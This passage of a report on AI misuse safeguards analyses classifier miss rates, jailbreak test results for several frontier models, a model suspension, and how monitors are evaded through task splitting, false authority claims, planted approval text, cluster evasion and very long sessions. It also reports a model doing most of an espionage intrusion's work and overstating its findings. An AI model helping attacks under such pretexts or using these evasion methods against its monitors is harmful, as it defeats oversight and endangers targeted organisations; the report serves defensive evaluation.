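Some attackers also don't need the model for every step. In Guru and colleagues' data, the median banned account had used Claude for 16 different attack techniques, which would give a classifier many chances to flag it. But 67% of the accounts had used it to develop malware, and only 6.5% to move between machines inside a victim's network. Someone who wants help with one piece of malware and can do the rest without AI may need the classifier to miss only a few exchanges.

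Suspending accounts limits the number of tries. If the service suspends an account at its first flag, the average number of harmful exchanges that pass before then is

0.07 / 0.93 = 0.075.

A thousand attackers with one account each would get about 75 harmful exchanges through in total, and 930 of the attackers would get none through. An attacker who could keep opening new accounts would use up about 13 accounts for each exchange that passed. The value of suspension therefore depends heavily on how hard it is to open another account.

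### When one jailbreak works everywhere

All of these calculations assume that missing one request doesn't change the classifier's chance of missing the next. A universal jailbreak violates this assumption, because whatever gets the first request past the classifier also works on the second and third.

Suppose one attacker in 100 has a jailbreak that always works, and the classifier misses 7% of everyone else's harmful exchanges. The jailbreak raises the chance that a random attacker completes three steps from 0.03% to about 1%. The chance is still about 1% for a 50-step attack, because the attacker with the jailbreak passes every step. Suspending accounts at the first flag doesn't stop this attacker, who never triggers one. Under this rule, if each attacker with the jailbreak sends 200 harmful exchanges, the average number that pass per attacker, across all attackers, rises from 0.075 to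 about 2.

A jailbreak that evades screening on one request can also evade it on later ones, as OpenAI found when testing GPT-5.6. With the best automatically discovered jailbreak, the model initially solved 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, even though safeguards could intervene across hundreds of tool calls. If each call were screened independently with a 7% miss rate, the chance of getting even 20 calls through would be practically zero. Fixes can also carry over between requests. After OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, the model solved none of the tasks with the same jailbreak.

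Misses can also cluster without a universal jailbreak. In Alfano and colleagues' replay of attacks on Beam, 87 successful attacks escaped Iris. If these had been spread at random over the 88 harmful behaviours, about 55 of the behaviours would have had at least one, but only 16 did. Beam's refusals and Iris together therefore blocked most behaviours more reliably than the average suggests, and a few much less reliably.

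Adding a layer of protection helps less when it misses the same attacks as the existing layers. Two layers that each miss 7% of attacks would together miss 0.49% if their failures were independent, but still 7% if both failed on the same attacks. For this reason, OpenAI trains its models' refusals on biological misuse separately from its classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier worked better together than two text classifiers, and they attribute this to less closely correlated scores.

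### False alarms over a long session

Repetition also works against harmless users. With a 0.05% chance of a false alarm per exchange, the probability of at least one in a session of 200 exchanges is

1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰ = 9.5%.

At a false positive rate of 0.05% per exchange, the chance of at least one false positive over 1,000 exchanges is 39%. To keep the chance over 200 exchanges at 1%, the developer would need a rate of 0.005% per exchange, ten times lower. The second stage in the earlier example cuts the rate to 0.001% per exchange, which lowers the chance over 200 exchanges to 0.2%.

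These figures also assume that false alarms occur independently, but false alarms cluster by type of work, so most programmers would see fewer interruptions than average and malware analysts many more. Setting thresholds on whole sessions, as Alfano and colleagues did for Iris, avoids this assumption. When developers publish only a false-alarm rate per exchange, users of long-running agents cannot tell how often their work will be interrupted.

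Suspending accounts at the first flag would therefore punish many harmless users, especially those who use the model most. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies the same dilemma in computer networks, where acting on every signal is costly but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise.

A simple version is to block each flagged exchange but suspend the account only at the third flag. A harmless user with 1,000 exchanges would then have a 1.4% chance of suspension, compared with 39% if the account were suspended at the first flag. An attacker would get an average of 0.23 harmful exchanges through before suspension instead of 0.075. Waiting lets little extra harm through in this example because the classifier still blocks what it flags. The policy would be less attractive if false flags clustered on particular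 users, since a malware analyst could easily reach three in an afternoon.

### What zero failures can prove

If a safeguard blocks every attack in a test, its true miss rate could still be above zero. With a miss rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound, at 95% confidence, of approximately

*p* = 3 / *n*.

A classifier that blocks 100 attacks in a row could therefore still have a miss rate of up to 3%, and it would have to block about 3,000 in a row to lower that bound to 0.1%. OpenAI used the same reasoning in a study of rare misbehaviour in about 100,000 conversations. An event with a rate of 0.003% would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample that size.

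The bound applies to false alarms too. GLM-5.3 Flash, one of the text monitors compared with Iris, flagged none of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. Using a slightly more cautious formula, Alfano and colleagues put the upper limit on its false positive rate at 0.12%. At that limit, a service with a million such sessions a day would interrupt 1,200 of them.

For attacks, the bound covers only attempts like those in the test. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks one jailbreak technique, which Amazon researchers discovered, in over 99% of cases. Repeating that technique more times would not show how the classifier handles a different one.

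Attempts by the same person aren't independent either, since red-teamers build on what they have learned. Hours of effort can be a more useful unit. In about 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that bypassed Anthropic's production weapons classifiers and got full answers to all eight questions. If such jailbreaks are found at a steady rate, this result is consistent with one roughly every 580 hours, which is about a week of full-time work for fifteen people.

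### Blocked requests and avoided harm

"Misuse prevented" can refer to four different quantities:

- **Requests blocked:** exchanges that the system stopped, rightly or wrongly.
- **Attacks stopped:** attacks that failed because of the safeguards.
- **Attackers deterred:** people who gave up on the model, or never tried it, because of the safeguards.
- **Harm avoided:** the damage that would have happened without the safeguards, minus the damage that happened with them.

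Developers publish most about blocked requests, which are the easiest to count but also the easiest to misread. In the one-stage example, the service blocks about 50,930 exchanges, of which 930 are harmful. The count also changes with the policy, even if attackers behave the same. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin but also began letting all users search source code for vulnerabilities, and either change would affect the number of blocks.

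OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times as much "potentially harmful activity" as its earlier safeguards. If all of the extra activity were harmful and the traffic were the same, the earlier safeguards would have missed at least 90% of harmful activity. More likely, much of the increase came from borderline requests that the earlier safeguards had allowed.

Evidence about stopped attacks comes mostly from case studies and account bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But a ban can come after the damage, as in Guru and colleagues' highest-risk case, a group that had already broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Trends in ban data are also hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts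 rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of their study, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

Attackers who are deterred leave almost no record in a developer's logs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the cases in Anthropic's report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one, a case of distillation (using a model's outputs to train another), involved Fable or Mythos-class models. Stronger safeguards may have deterred attackers, but the pattern could have other causes. Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of the report's nine months, most Mythos access was limited to selected partners, and some misuse may have gone unnoticed. Attackers may also have found the weaker models good enough.

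Harm avoided matters most and is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on what attackers do after a block. If safeguards stop 88 of 100 attacks, but 60 of the 88 blocked attackers succeed with another model, the safeguards have prevented 28 attacks. In Anthropic's tests of the Amazon technique, for example, every other model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration, so blocking it on Fable 5 alone would have kept little from an attacker.

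## What safeguard tests and public releases have shown

Developers test their safeguards before releasing a model and publish many of the results in its system card. The same safeguards may stop every attack in one test and fail within hours in another, usually because the tests were of different kinds.

### Three kinds of test

In a fixed-set test, every model gets the same list of prompts, and the tester counts how many of the prompts get a harmful answer. OpenAI built such a set for GPT-6 Astra by having attacking models, including its automated red-teamer GPT-Red, write jailbreaks against earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that played no part in Astra's training, which helps show whether Astra learned anything beyond recognising familiar attacks.

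Fixed sets of prompts are good for comparing models because every model faces the same prompts. But the comparison is unfair to older models if the prompts were written to defeat them, and OpenAI says this is why GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower. Real attackers can also use prompts that aren't in the set.

In a replay test, the tester reruns recorded attacks, as Alfano and colleagues did with the Iris probe. Developers use replays to check that a fix works and that a new release hasn't brought back an old weakness. But recorded attacks can't adapt to a new defence, so a perfect result means only that those attacks no longer work in that form.

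An adaptive attacker sees how the safeguard responds and changes approach. This is the closest of the three to what a determined criminal would do. A successful attack proves that the safeguard can be bypassed, but there may still be a way to bypass it if the testers fail, since their time and access were limited.

Testers' access can make an adaptive test easier or harder than a real attack. Testers who can read the safety reasoner's reasoning learn why an attempt failed, which an ordinary customer can't do. But testers who can only type into a web page, and can't automate their attempts, are worse off than a criminal with a paid API account.

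Test results also depend on what counts as a successful jailbreak. A jailbreak may work on one task or on nearly all of them, and some jailbreaks impair the model so much that it is of little use. Developers therefore often run a jailbroken model on a cybersecurity benchmark to measure how much of its ability remains.

### GPT-5.5: six hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The institute's testers developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. According to OpenAI, the jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber request the company had supplied, including in multi-turn agent sessions. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the same account of the jailbreak.

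OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. The version it gave the institute for a second check had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

Other outside red-teamers had also attacked GPT-5.5, and OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from their campaigns. This is good evidence that OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses those testers found, but much weaker evidence about whether the launch version would have withstood another six hours of work by the institute. The six-hour figure describes the safeguards before the fix, so it doesn't measure the launch version.

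### GPT-5.6: 700,000 GPU-hours and a month of outside testing

Before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That is about 80 years of computing on one Nvidia A100, the chip OpenAI uses as its unit.

OpenAI ran the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in open-source software. With blocking off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With blocking on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%.

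The comparison isolates the blocking system's contribution, which few published tests do. The model would attempt these tasks with or without a jailbreak, so the fall from 83.0% to 10.0% must come from the blocking. The blocking system stopped about seven-eighths of what the model could otherwise have done, against the strongest attack that OpenAI's search had found. The later fall to 0%, after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, comes from replaying that one attack and applies only to it.

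Four private red-teaming organisations worked for more than a month, starting on 3 June. OpenAI let them see the safety reasoner's reasoning and the classifiers' labels as they worked. They looked for jailbreaks that worked on several prohibited requests, and OpenAI then tried the promising ones on longer benchmark tasks. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch, but it does not say how many there were or how serious they were.

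The UK institute had similar access, along with the exact wording of the policy, and tested the safeguards over several rounds. After each round, OpenAI improved the system based on the institute's reports. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long agentic tasks, including finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they appeared not to lower its performance on public benchmarks. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

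This is the most worrying outside result for any model covered here. OpenAI points out that real attackers would not have the institute's inside view of the system. They would presumably need longer, though nobody has measured how much longer. But the inside view doesn't explain why the system kept failing after each round of fixes. The repeated failures suggest that OpenAI was blocking individual attacks faster than it was fixing the weaknesses behind them.

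This did not show up in scores on fixed test sets, which on their own might suggest that the problem was nearly solved. On challenging cyber conversations from real traffic, GPT-5.6 Sol's own responses scored 0.981 out of 1 for safety, up from 0.928 for GPT-5.5. They scored 0.998 on synthetic conversations.

Sol's safeguards reportedly block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones. This is also weak evidence of resistance to jailbreaks, because an expert who knows how to avoid the safeguards could still get through. OpenAI found that Sol's safety reasoner did about as well in offline tests as the one for GPT-5.5, so a more accurate reasoner probably doesn't explain the increase.

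### GPT-6 Astra: the model and its classifiers

OpenAI put more effort into the model's own refusals for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Astra scored 91.5% on OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the improvement came from those refusals alone, not from the classifiers.

If those jailbreaks came from the fixed set that attackers wrote against earlier models, the choice of attacks explains part of the gap, because Sol would do badly on attacks designed to beat models like Sol. A separate test gives better evidence. Its attackers could change strategy over many turns and were quite different from those OpenAI had used in training, and Astra still held up better than earlier models. Under the test's strict scoring, a model failed if it gave unsafe help in any one of its allotted attempts.

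It is harder to say how much the classifiers add to this. Astra's misuse monitor has the same design as GPT-5.6's, which caught 80.6% of a difficult set of cyber cases. If the monitors caught the same share of the jailbreaks that got past each model's refusals, about 1.6% of all jailbreaks would succeed against Astra and 8% against Sol. The real figures could be much higher or lower, because a jailbreak that gets past a model's refusals may also get past the monitor, and the 80.6% comes from cases that weren't all jailbreaks.

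OpenAI tested Astra and its safeguards together. It took cyber jailbreaks from earlier reports and replayed them on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit for known flaws in the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Neither these jailbreaks nor systematic variations on established attacks produced an exploit that met OpenAI's criteria. However, new searches found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

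OpenAI counted about 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of this search. The count leaves out the rest of the search and all the computing that the attacking models used, so it does not show that Astra got less testing than GPT-5.6. OpenAI also says its newer attackers achieve more with the same computing power.

Four private red-teaming organisations also tested Astra, OpenAI's first Critical model. None found a qualifying jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks behaviour the policy prohibits while leaving the model able to do the work. This is a better outside result than either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 achieved. But OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the testing took, and its account of the red-teaming includes no test of Astra's cyber safeguards by the UK institute, which broke those of both predecessors and has the best record of any tester against OpenAI's safeguards.

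Astra's results also don't apply to the whole GPT-6 family. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, cheaper models that OpenAI added later in September, have the GPT-5.6 safeguards. As of late November, OpenAI's recent releases did not include a system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the current flagship. The September tests are a reasonable starting point for judging that model, but a new model needs its own activation classifiers, which can have new gaps.

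### Claude Fable 5 before its release

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says it doesn't expect the safeguards to be perfect, but expects them to survive "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". This is a useful standard because outsiders can check it.

The safeguards are a cascade of a probe and a text classifier. Anthropic gave long agentic tasks extra weight in the classifiers' training data, reasoning that these tasks make widespread abuse possible.

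For most of the tests, Anthropic wrote realistic offensive tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability, building ransomware or a worm, or breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would point to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. Many testers attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards, rather than Fable 5 itself. The table gives the results as of the launch on 9 June.

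| Tester | Target | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single requests within hours; later, some multi-step agent work, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task; none universal |
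| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack; about five on another | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Fable-style classifiers | About 20 hours | No success at creating ransomware |
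| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No task completed; inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No compliance with single harmful requests |

The first and last rows show how much results depend on the kind of test. Both testers used the launch version of the safeguards. None of the thirty published jailbreaks worked, but the institute's experts needed only a few hours to devise one that got answers to single requests about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

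Compared with Anthropic's prediction, the safeguards did poorly on single requests and fairly well on long tasks. After about two more days, the institute's jailbreak sometimes allowed several malicious steps in a row, but the testers couldn't reliably complete a whole task. They were still working on it when Fable 5 launched.

The institute warns against concluding that Fable 5 was much harder to break than GPT-5.5, which was broken in six hours. It says the effort involved doesn't measure relative robustness, because its testers had little time and had to adapt their methods to a new kind of long agentic test.

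The bounties, which Anthropic ran with the security company Gray Swan, involved far more attempts but placed tighter limits on the attackers. Participants had no API access, which ruled out heavy automation, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Under those limits, they spent 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which is consistent with finding one about every 330 hours on average. Only the 2,000 private submissions targeted Fable 5 itself. Anthropic later continued the private programme as hourly paid work, partly because it was so difficult that participants might lose interest.

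Anthropic tested its safeguards with an automated attacker, a version of Opus 4.7 without refusal training. The attacker could rewind, and it could break a task into smaller pieces, as a real attacker might. It completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, both with their default safeguards, compared with 5% against Fable 5. Because the attacker and the tasks were the same each time, this is the clearest evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were much stricter than those on earlier Claude models.

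Like recall, it does not measure false alarms. According to SC Media, Anthropic also said that most of the tasks were simple, some no harder than encrypting files on a remote server, and that it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex, realistic tasks.

Anthropic also ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench with nobody trying to evade the safeguards. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. Although runs could last up to 300 turns, 27 is late for a task that was openly about building exploits. Anthropic doesn't report how far the model had got when the safeguards flagged each run, so the 99% detection rate doesn't show how much harmful work they prevented.

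### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after the launch, on Friday 12 June, Anthropic turned off both models for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control directive at 5:21 that afternoon barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by shutting everyone out. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department.

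The safeguards were apparently the reason for the directive. According to Anthropic, it came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around them. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. This explanation is plausible, but it is Anthropic's own account. The company says the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, and on the day it could offer only its "understanding" of events.

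The directive also covered Mythos 5, although only selected partners could use it. Mythos 5 and the public version, Fable 5, are the same model with different safeguards, so a serious enough bypass of Fable 5's classifiers would give the public the abilities of Mythos 5.

Anthropic argues that this bypass was far less serious than that. Many of the weaker models that could write the same demonstration, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could also find the same vulnerabilities. The company describes the behaviour as routine defensive work that Fable 5 blocked only because of its wide safety margin.

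That is convincing about the harm, but less so about the safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block exploit development, and code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw is at least close to that. So the classifiers probably missed something they were meant to catch, even if an attacker could have got it elsewhere.

Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a commercial model. It said that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by the leading developers. GPT-5.6 gives this argument some support. OpenAI released it nine days after the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, even though the UK institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. However, a bypass is more dangerous on a more capable model, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than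 any other model at the time.

### What changed before access returned

The main technical change was the new classifier that Anthropic trained, in close cooperation with the government, to block Amazon's technique. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

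The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but it published no figures from those tests. If this account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when the government issued the directive.

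On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned worldwide the next day, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. Anthropic presents the new classifier as its answer to the report, but it doesn't say that the government made the classifier a condition of lifting the controls. A classifier for Fable 5 also couldn't explain why some organisations regained access to Mythos 5, since that version has fewer safeguards by design.

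Anthropic also changed how it would deal with future bypasses. It promised designated government partners earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, and said it would notify the government of significant jailbreaks. It also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

The dispute had also exposed the lack of any agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four things:

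- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, where 4 is Critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0.

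On this scale, the technique in Amazon's report would probably score 0, since weaker models could do the same things without it. The UK institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 would score high on breadth. The scale helps separate whether a safeguard failed from whether the failure gave attackers anything new, two questions that were confused in June. But the developer is usually the first to judge the capability gain, and it has an interest in finding none.

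### Fable 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. In June, Anthropic made a different claim about Fable 5, that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The September claim would still be true if someone had found a jailbreak rated High, level 3 on the new scale. Even a universal jailbreak might be rated below Critical if it were secret and needed great skill to use.

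Fable 5.1 is also more capable than Fable 5 at cyber tasks, so a failure of its safeguards could do more damage. Anthropic responded with the wider safety margin, although it says the classifiers now produce fewer unintended blocks than Fable 5's did at launch.

Tested without the extra safeguards, Fable 5.1's underlying model refused malicious agentic coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. But it complied with misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, and it was quicker to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify. OpenAI strengthened Astra's own resistance to jailbreaks, while Fable 5.1 depends more heavily on its classifiers to stop an attacker with a good cover story.

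## Why some misuse goes undetected

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Real attackers used a convincing cover story to get past Claude's refusals a year before Fable 5.1 came out. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of intrusions succeeded.

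The group built a program around Claude Code that broke each intrusion into technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a stolen password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude they worked for real cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. Claude also hindered the attackers by often overstating its findings and sometimes reporting credentials that didn't work.

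Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the program made several requests a second. Investigators spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as they found them.

Anthropic doesn't say which detector first flagged the campaign, but the sequence of events suggests that it was offline monitoring. By then, refusal training had failed and the group had broken into some of its targets. The case predates the automatic cyber blocks that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, so it is weak evidence of how well today's inline classifiers would have done. But the group's two main methods, dividing the task and giving a false pretext, are still hard for classifiers to detect.

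### Inputs crafted to mislead the classifier

Some attackers write their input so that the classifier gives harmful content a low score. They may present an attack as ordinary code review. If the classifier is a language model, they may also include text that imitates an approval or an earlier verdict that the content was harmless.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave six red-teamers two months and full access to a monitor's inner workings. The monitor missed 116 of the 644 sessions that used planted text, or 18%.

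An automated attacker can find weaknesses with few queries. Alfano and colleagues built one to produce training data for Iris and tested it on Beam with 100 harmful cyber objectives. It achieved half of them within 30 queries each and 84 within 256. An older method achieved 54 within the same limit of 256. The test measured Beam's defences without Iris, but an attacker could run the same kind of search against a classifier.

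Developers respond by finding inputs that evade detection before attackers do, and training on them. Each fix covers only attacks that somebody has found, so the UK AI Security Institute could keep breaking GPT-5.6's safeguards after every round of repairs. OpenAI thinks every model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

### Harmful projects split into harmless-looking steps

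A classifier that judges each request alone can miss a decomposition attack, because no single request has to be harmful. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed an early remedy called a sequential monitor. Each time a new request arrives, a language model reads it together with the earlier ones and estimates whether they serve a harmful goal. Each of their test tasks consisted of three to thirteen innocent-looking requests. Mixing in unrelated harmless requests made the goal harder to recognise.

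Pramod and colleagues tested a basic version of this monitor. Like their own monitor of overall intent, it caught most of the split-up tasks but usually flagged them too early, and it couldn't detect prompt injections.

A sequential monitor has little evidence to assess if the attacker starts a new conversation for each step. OpenAI's risk record for each account can help connect the steps, since repeated attempts to chain exploits may lead to a deeper review. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models often serve many people through one account, so OpenAI lets them attach an identifier for each end user. This helps only if the company supplies the identifiers, and an attacker can still open more accounts.

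### Attacks spread across accounts

Brown and colleagues built a test attack in which an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, had the real objective and assigned narrow tasks to instances of GPT-5.2, which received only what looked like routine engineering work. An ordinary monitor caught this attack about 20% of the time. At the same false positive rate, it caught nearly every attack that was split up within a single conversation.

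Their remedy is a stateful monitor, which remembers suspicious activity from many users. It works in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor gives the new request a suspicion score.
2. Another model turns the conversation so far into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The system compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters of conversations. It adds the conversation to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
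4. If the request looks fairly suspicious, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious material from other sessions, a language model reads the worst examples together and decides whether to refuse the request.

The third step makes the system fast enough for live use. With *N* past conversations and *M* clusters, each new request needs about *M* comparisons instead of *N*, and *M* is much smaller than *N*. The last step is slow but rarely runs, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

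The table shows how the two monitors did when the researchers hid attacks among harmless conversations. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations interrupted |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful, range of settings | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
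| 100 | Stateful, stricter setting | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary, loosened to match the row below | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful, looser setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The gain is modest. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused even one of its requests, so the attacker may already have achieved something by then. On a real service, far fewer than one in a hundred conversations are harmful, and the stateful monitor's lead narrows when the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large. Even at its lowest false positive rate in the table, the monitor would interrupt 14,700 of every million harmless conversations.

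The red-teamers found they could make related pieces of an attack look different enough to be placed in separate clusters. Brown and colleagues responded by comparing each request with several neighbouring clusters, but they acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence. To their surprise, the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same jailbreak in different accounts.

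Misuse can also go undetected when it comes through stolen accounts. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program use a model. Anthropic, which calls this attacker GTG-50029, says the requests blended in with the rightful owners' requests. The attacker got into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations.

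When an attacker uses a stolen key, the account's history is misleading because it mostly records an innocent customer's work. Banning the account also cuts off the victim, while the attacker moves to another key. But the inline classifiers still check each exchange as usual, unless the key belongs to someone with relaxed safeguards.

### What the extra memory costs in privacy

To link the parts of an attack spread across accounts, the developer has to compare different customers' conversations. In Brown and colleagues' design, the system embeds every conversation and keeps the suspicious ones for later comparison. The system could therefore use a penetration tester's confidential work when deciding on a stranger's request, and could refuse the tester's own request partly because of what strangers had written.

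Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". They worry that monitors flag many users whose requests the model was about to refuse anyway. People may then read those conversations even though the model gave no harmful help.

A developer can reduce the intrusion by storing less data and deleting it sooner, but a system that deleted everything after a day would struggle to connect the steps of a month-long campaign. Storing only embeddings would reveal less to a casual reader, but the final step needs the text. Account-level memory is less intrusive because it doesn't mix customers' data, and it is enough to detect attackers who stay on one account.

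### False claims of authority

GTG-1002's operators lied about who they were and whether they had permission, and a classifier can't check either claim from the conversation. Giving such claims little weight blocks more liars but also more honest testers.

Activity in other sessions can make a user's claim less plausible. One session testing a chemical company's network could be a legitimate job. A group that simultaneously probes technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies in several countries, at several requests a second, is much harder to explain as a security firm serving its clients. Memory across sessions could have helped against GTG-1002's pretext as well as its divided tasks, but it would help much less against someone who lies about a single target.

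### Very long sessions

A coding agent's session can exceed 500,000 tokens, and classifiers become less accurate as the text gets longer. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger) tested how well Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 detect dangerous actions by coding agents. The models missed these actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came before the original transcripts. Newer models may do better. Earlier tests of agent monitors rarely used transcripts of more than 100,000 tokens, so most could not have revealed the problem.

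Alfano and colleagues found that the probe Iris also became less accurate at locating harm later in a session, although it remained more accurate than the text monitors. Only 29 of these sessions had more than 128,000 tokens before the passage in question, and the later passages also differed in content, so length may not be the only cause. No session in Iris's main test exceeded about 221,000 tokens, so its recall on the longest real sessions is unknown.

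Martin and Roger recovered some of the lost accuracy by repeating the monitor's instructions at intervals through the transcript. Another option is to give the classifier shorter pieces of the transcript, but it may then fail to connect the steps of an attack that spans several pieces.

### Traffic unlike the training data

A classifier learns from examples that its developer could collect or invent. Real attackers may use other tools, write differently or try techniques that those examples don't include. This is probably one reason Iris missed more of the harmful sessions from real deployment than of the synthetic ones.

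The false alarm rate also varies with the source of the sessions. At the looser setting, Iris flagged 2.5% of harmless synthetic sessions but 19.3% of harmless sessions from Gray Swan, the security company whose attacks on Beam it had replayed. The second figure is uncertain (standard error 8.6 percentage points), but a developer who tested only on synthetic data would have expected far fewer interruptions.

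In many of the synthetic sessions, a language model simulated the replies from the agent's tools, and in long sessions those replies could contradict earlier events. Training on simulated tools still mostly transferred to real tools when the tasks came from the same collection, so the range of tasks and users seems to matter more than the realism of the tools.

The best remedy is to add real cases to the training data. After Guru and colleagues' study of banned accounts, Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk attackers and extended its probes to cover behaviour seen in those accounts. But an account enters such a sample only after an automated check or an investigator has noticed it, so the new training data still leaves out attackers whom both missed.

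### Mistakes inherited from the labels

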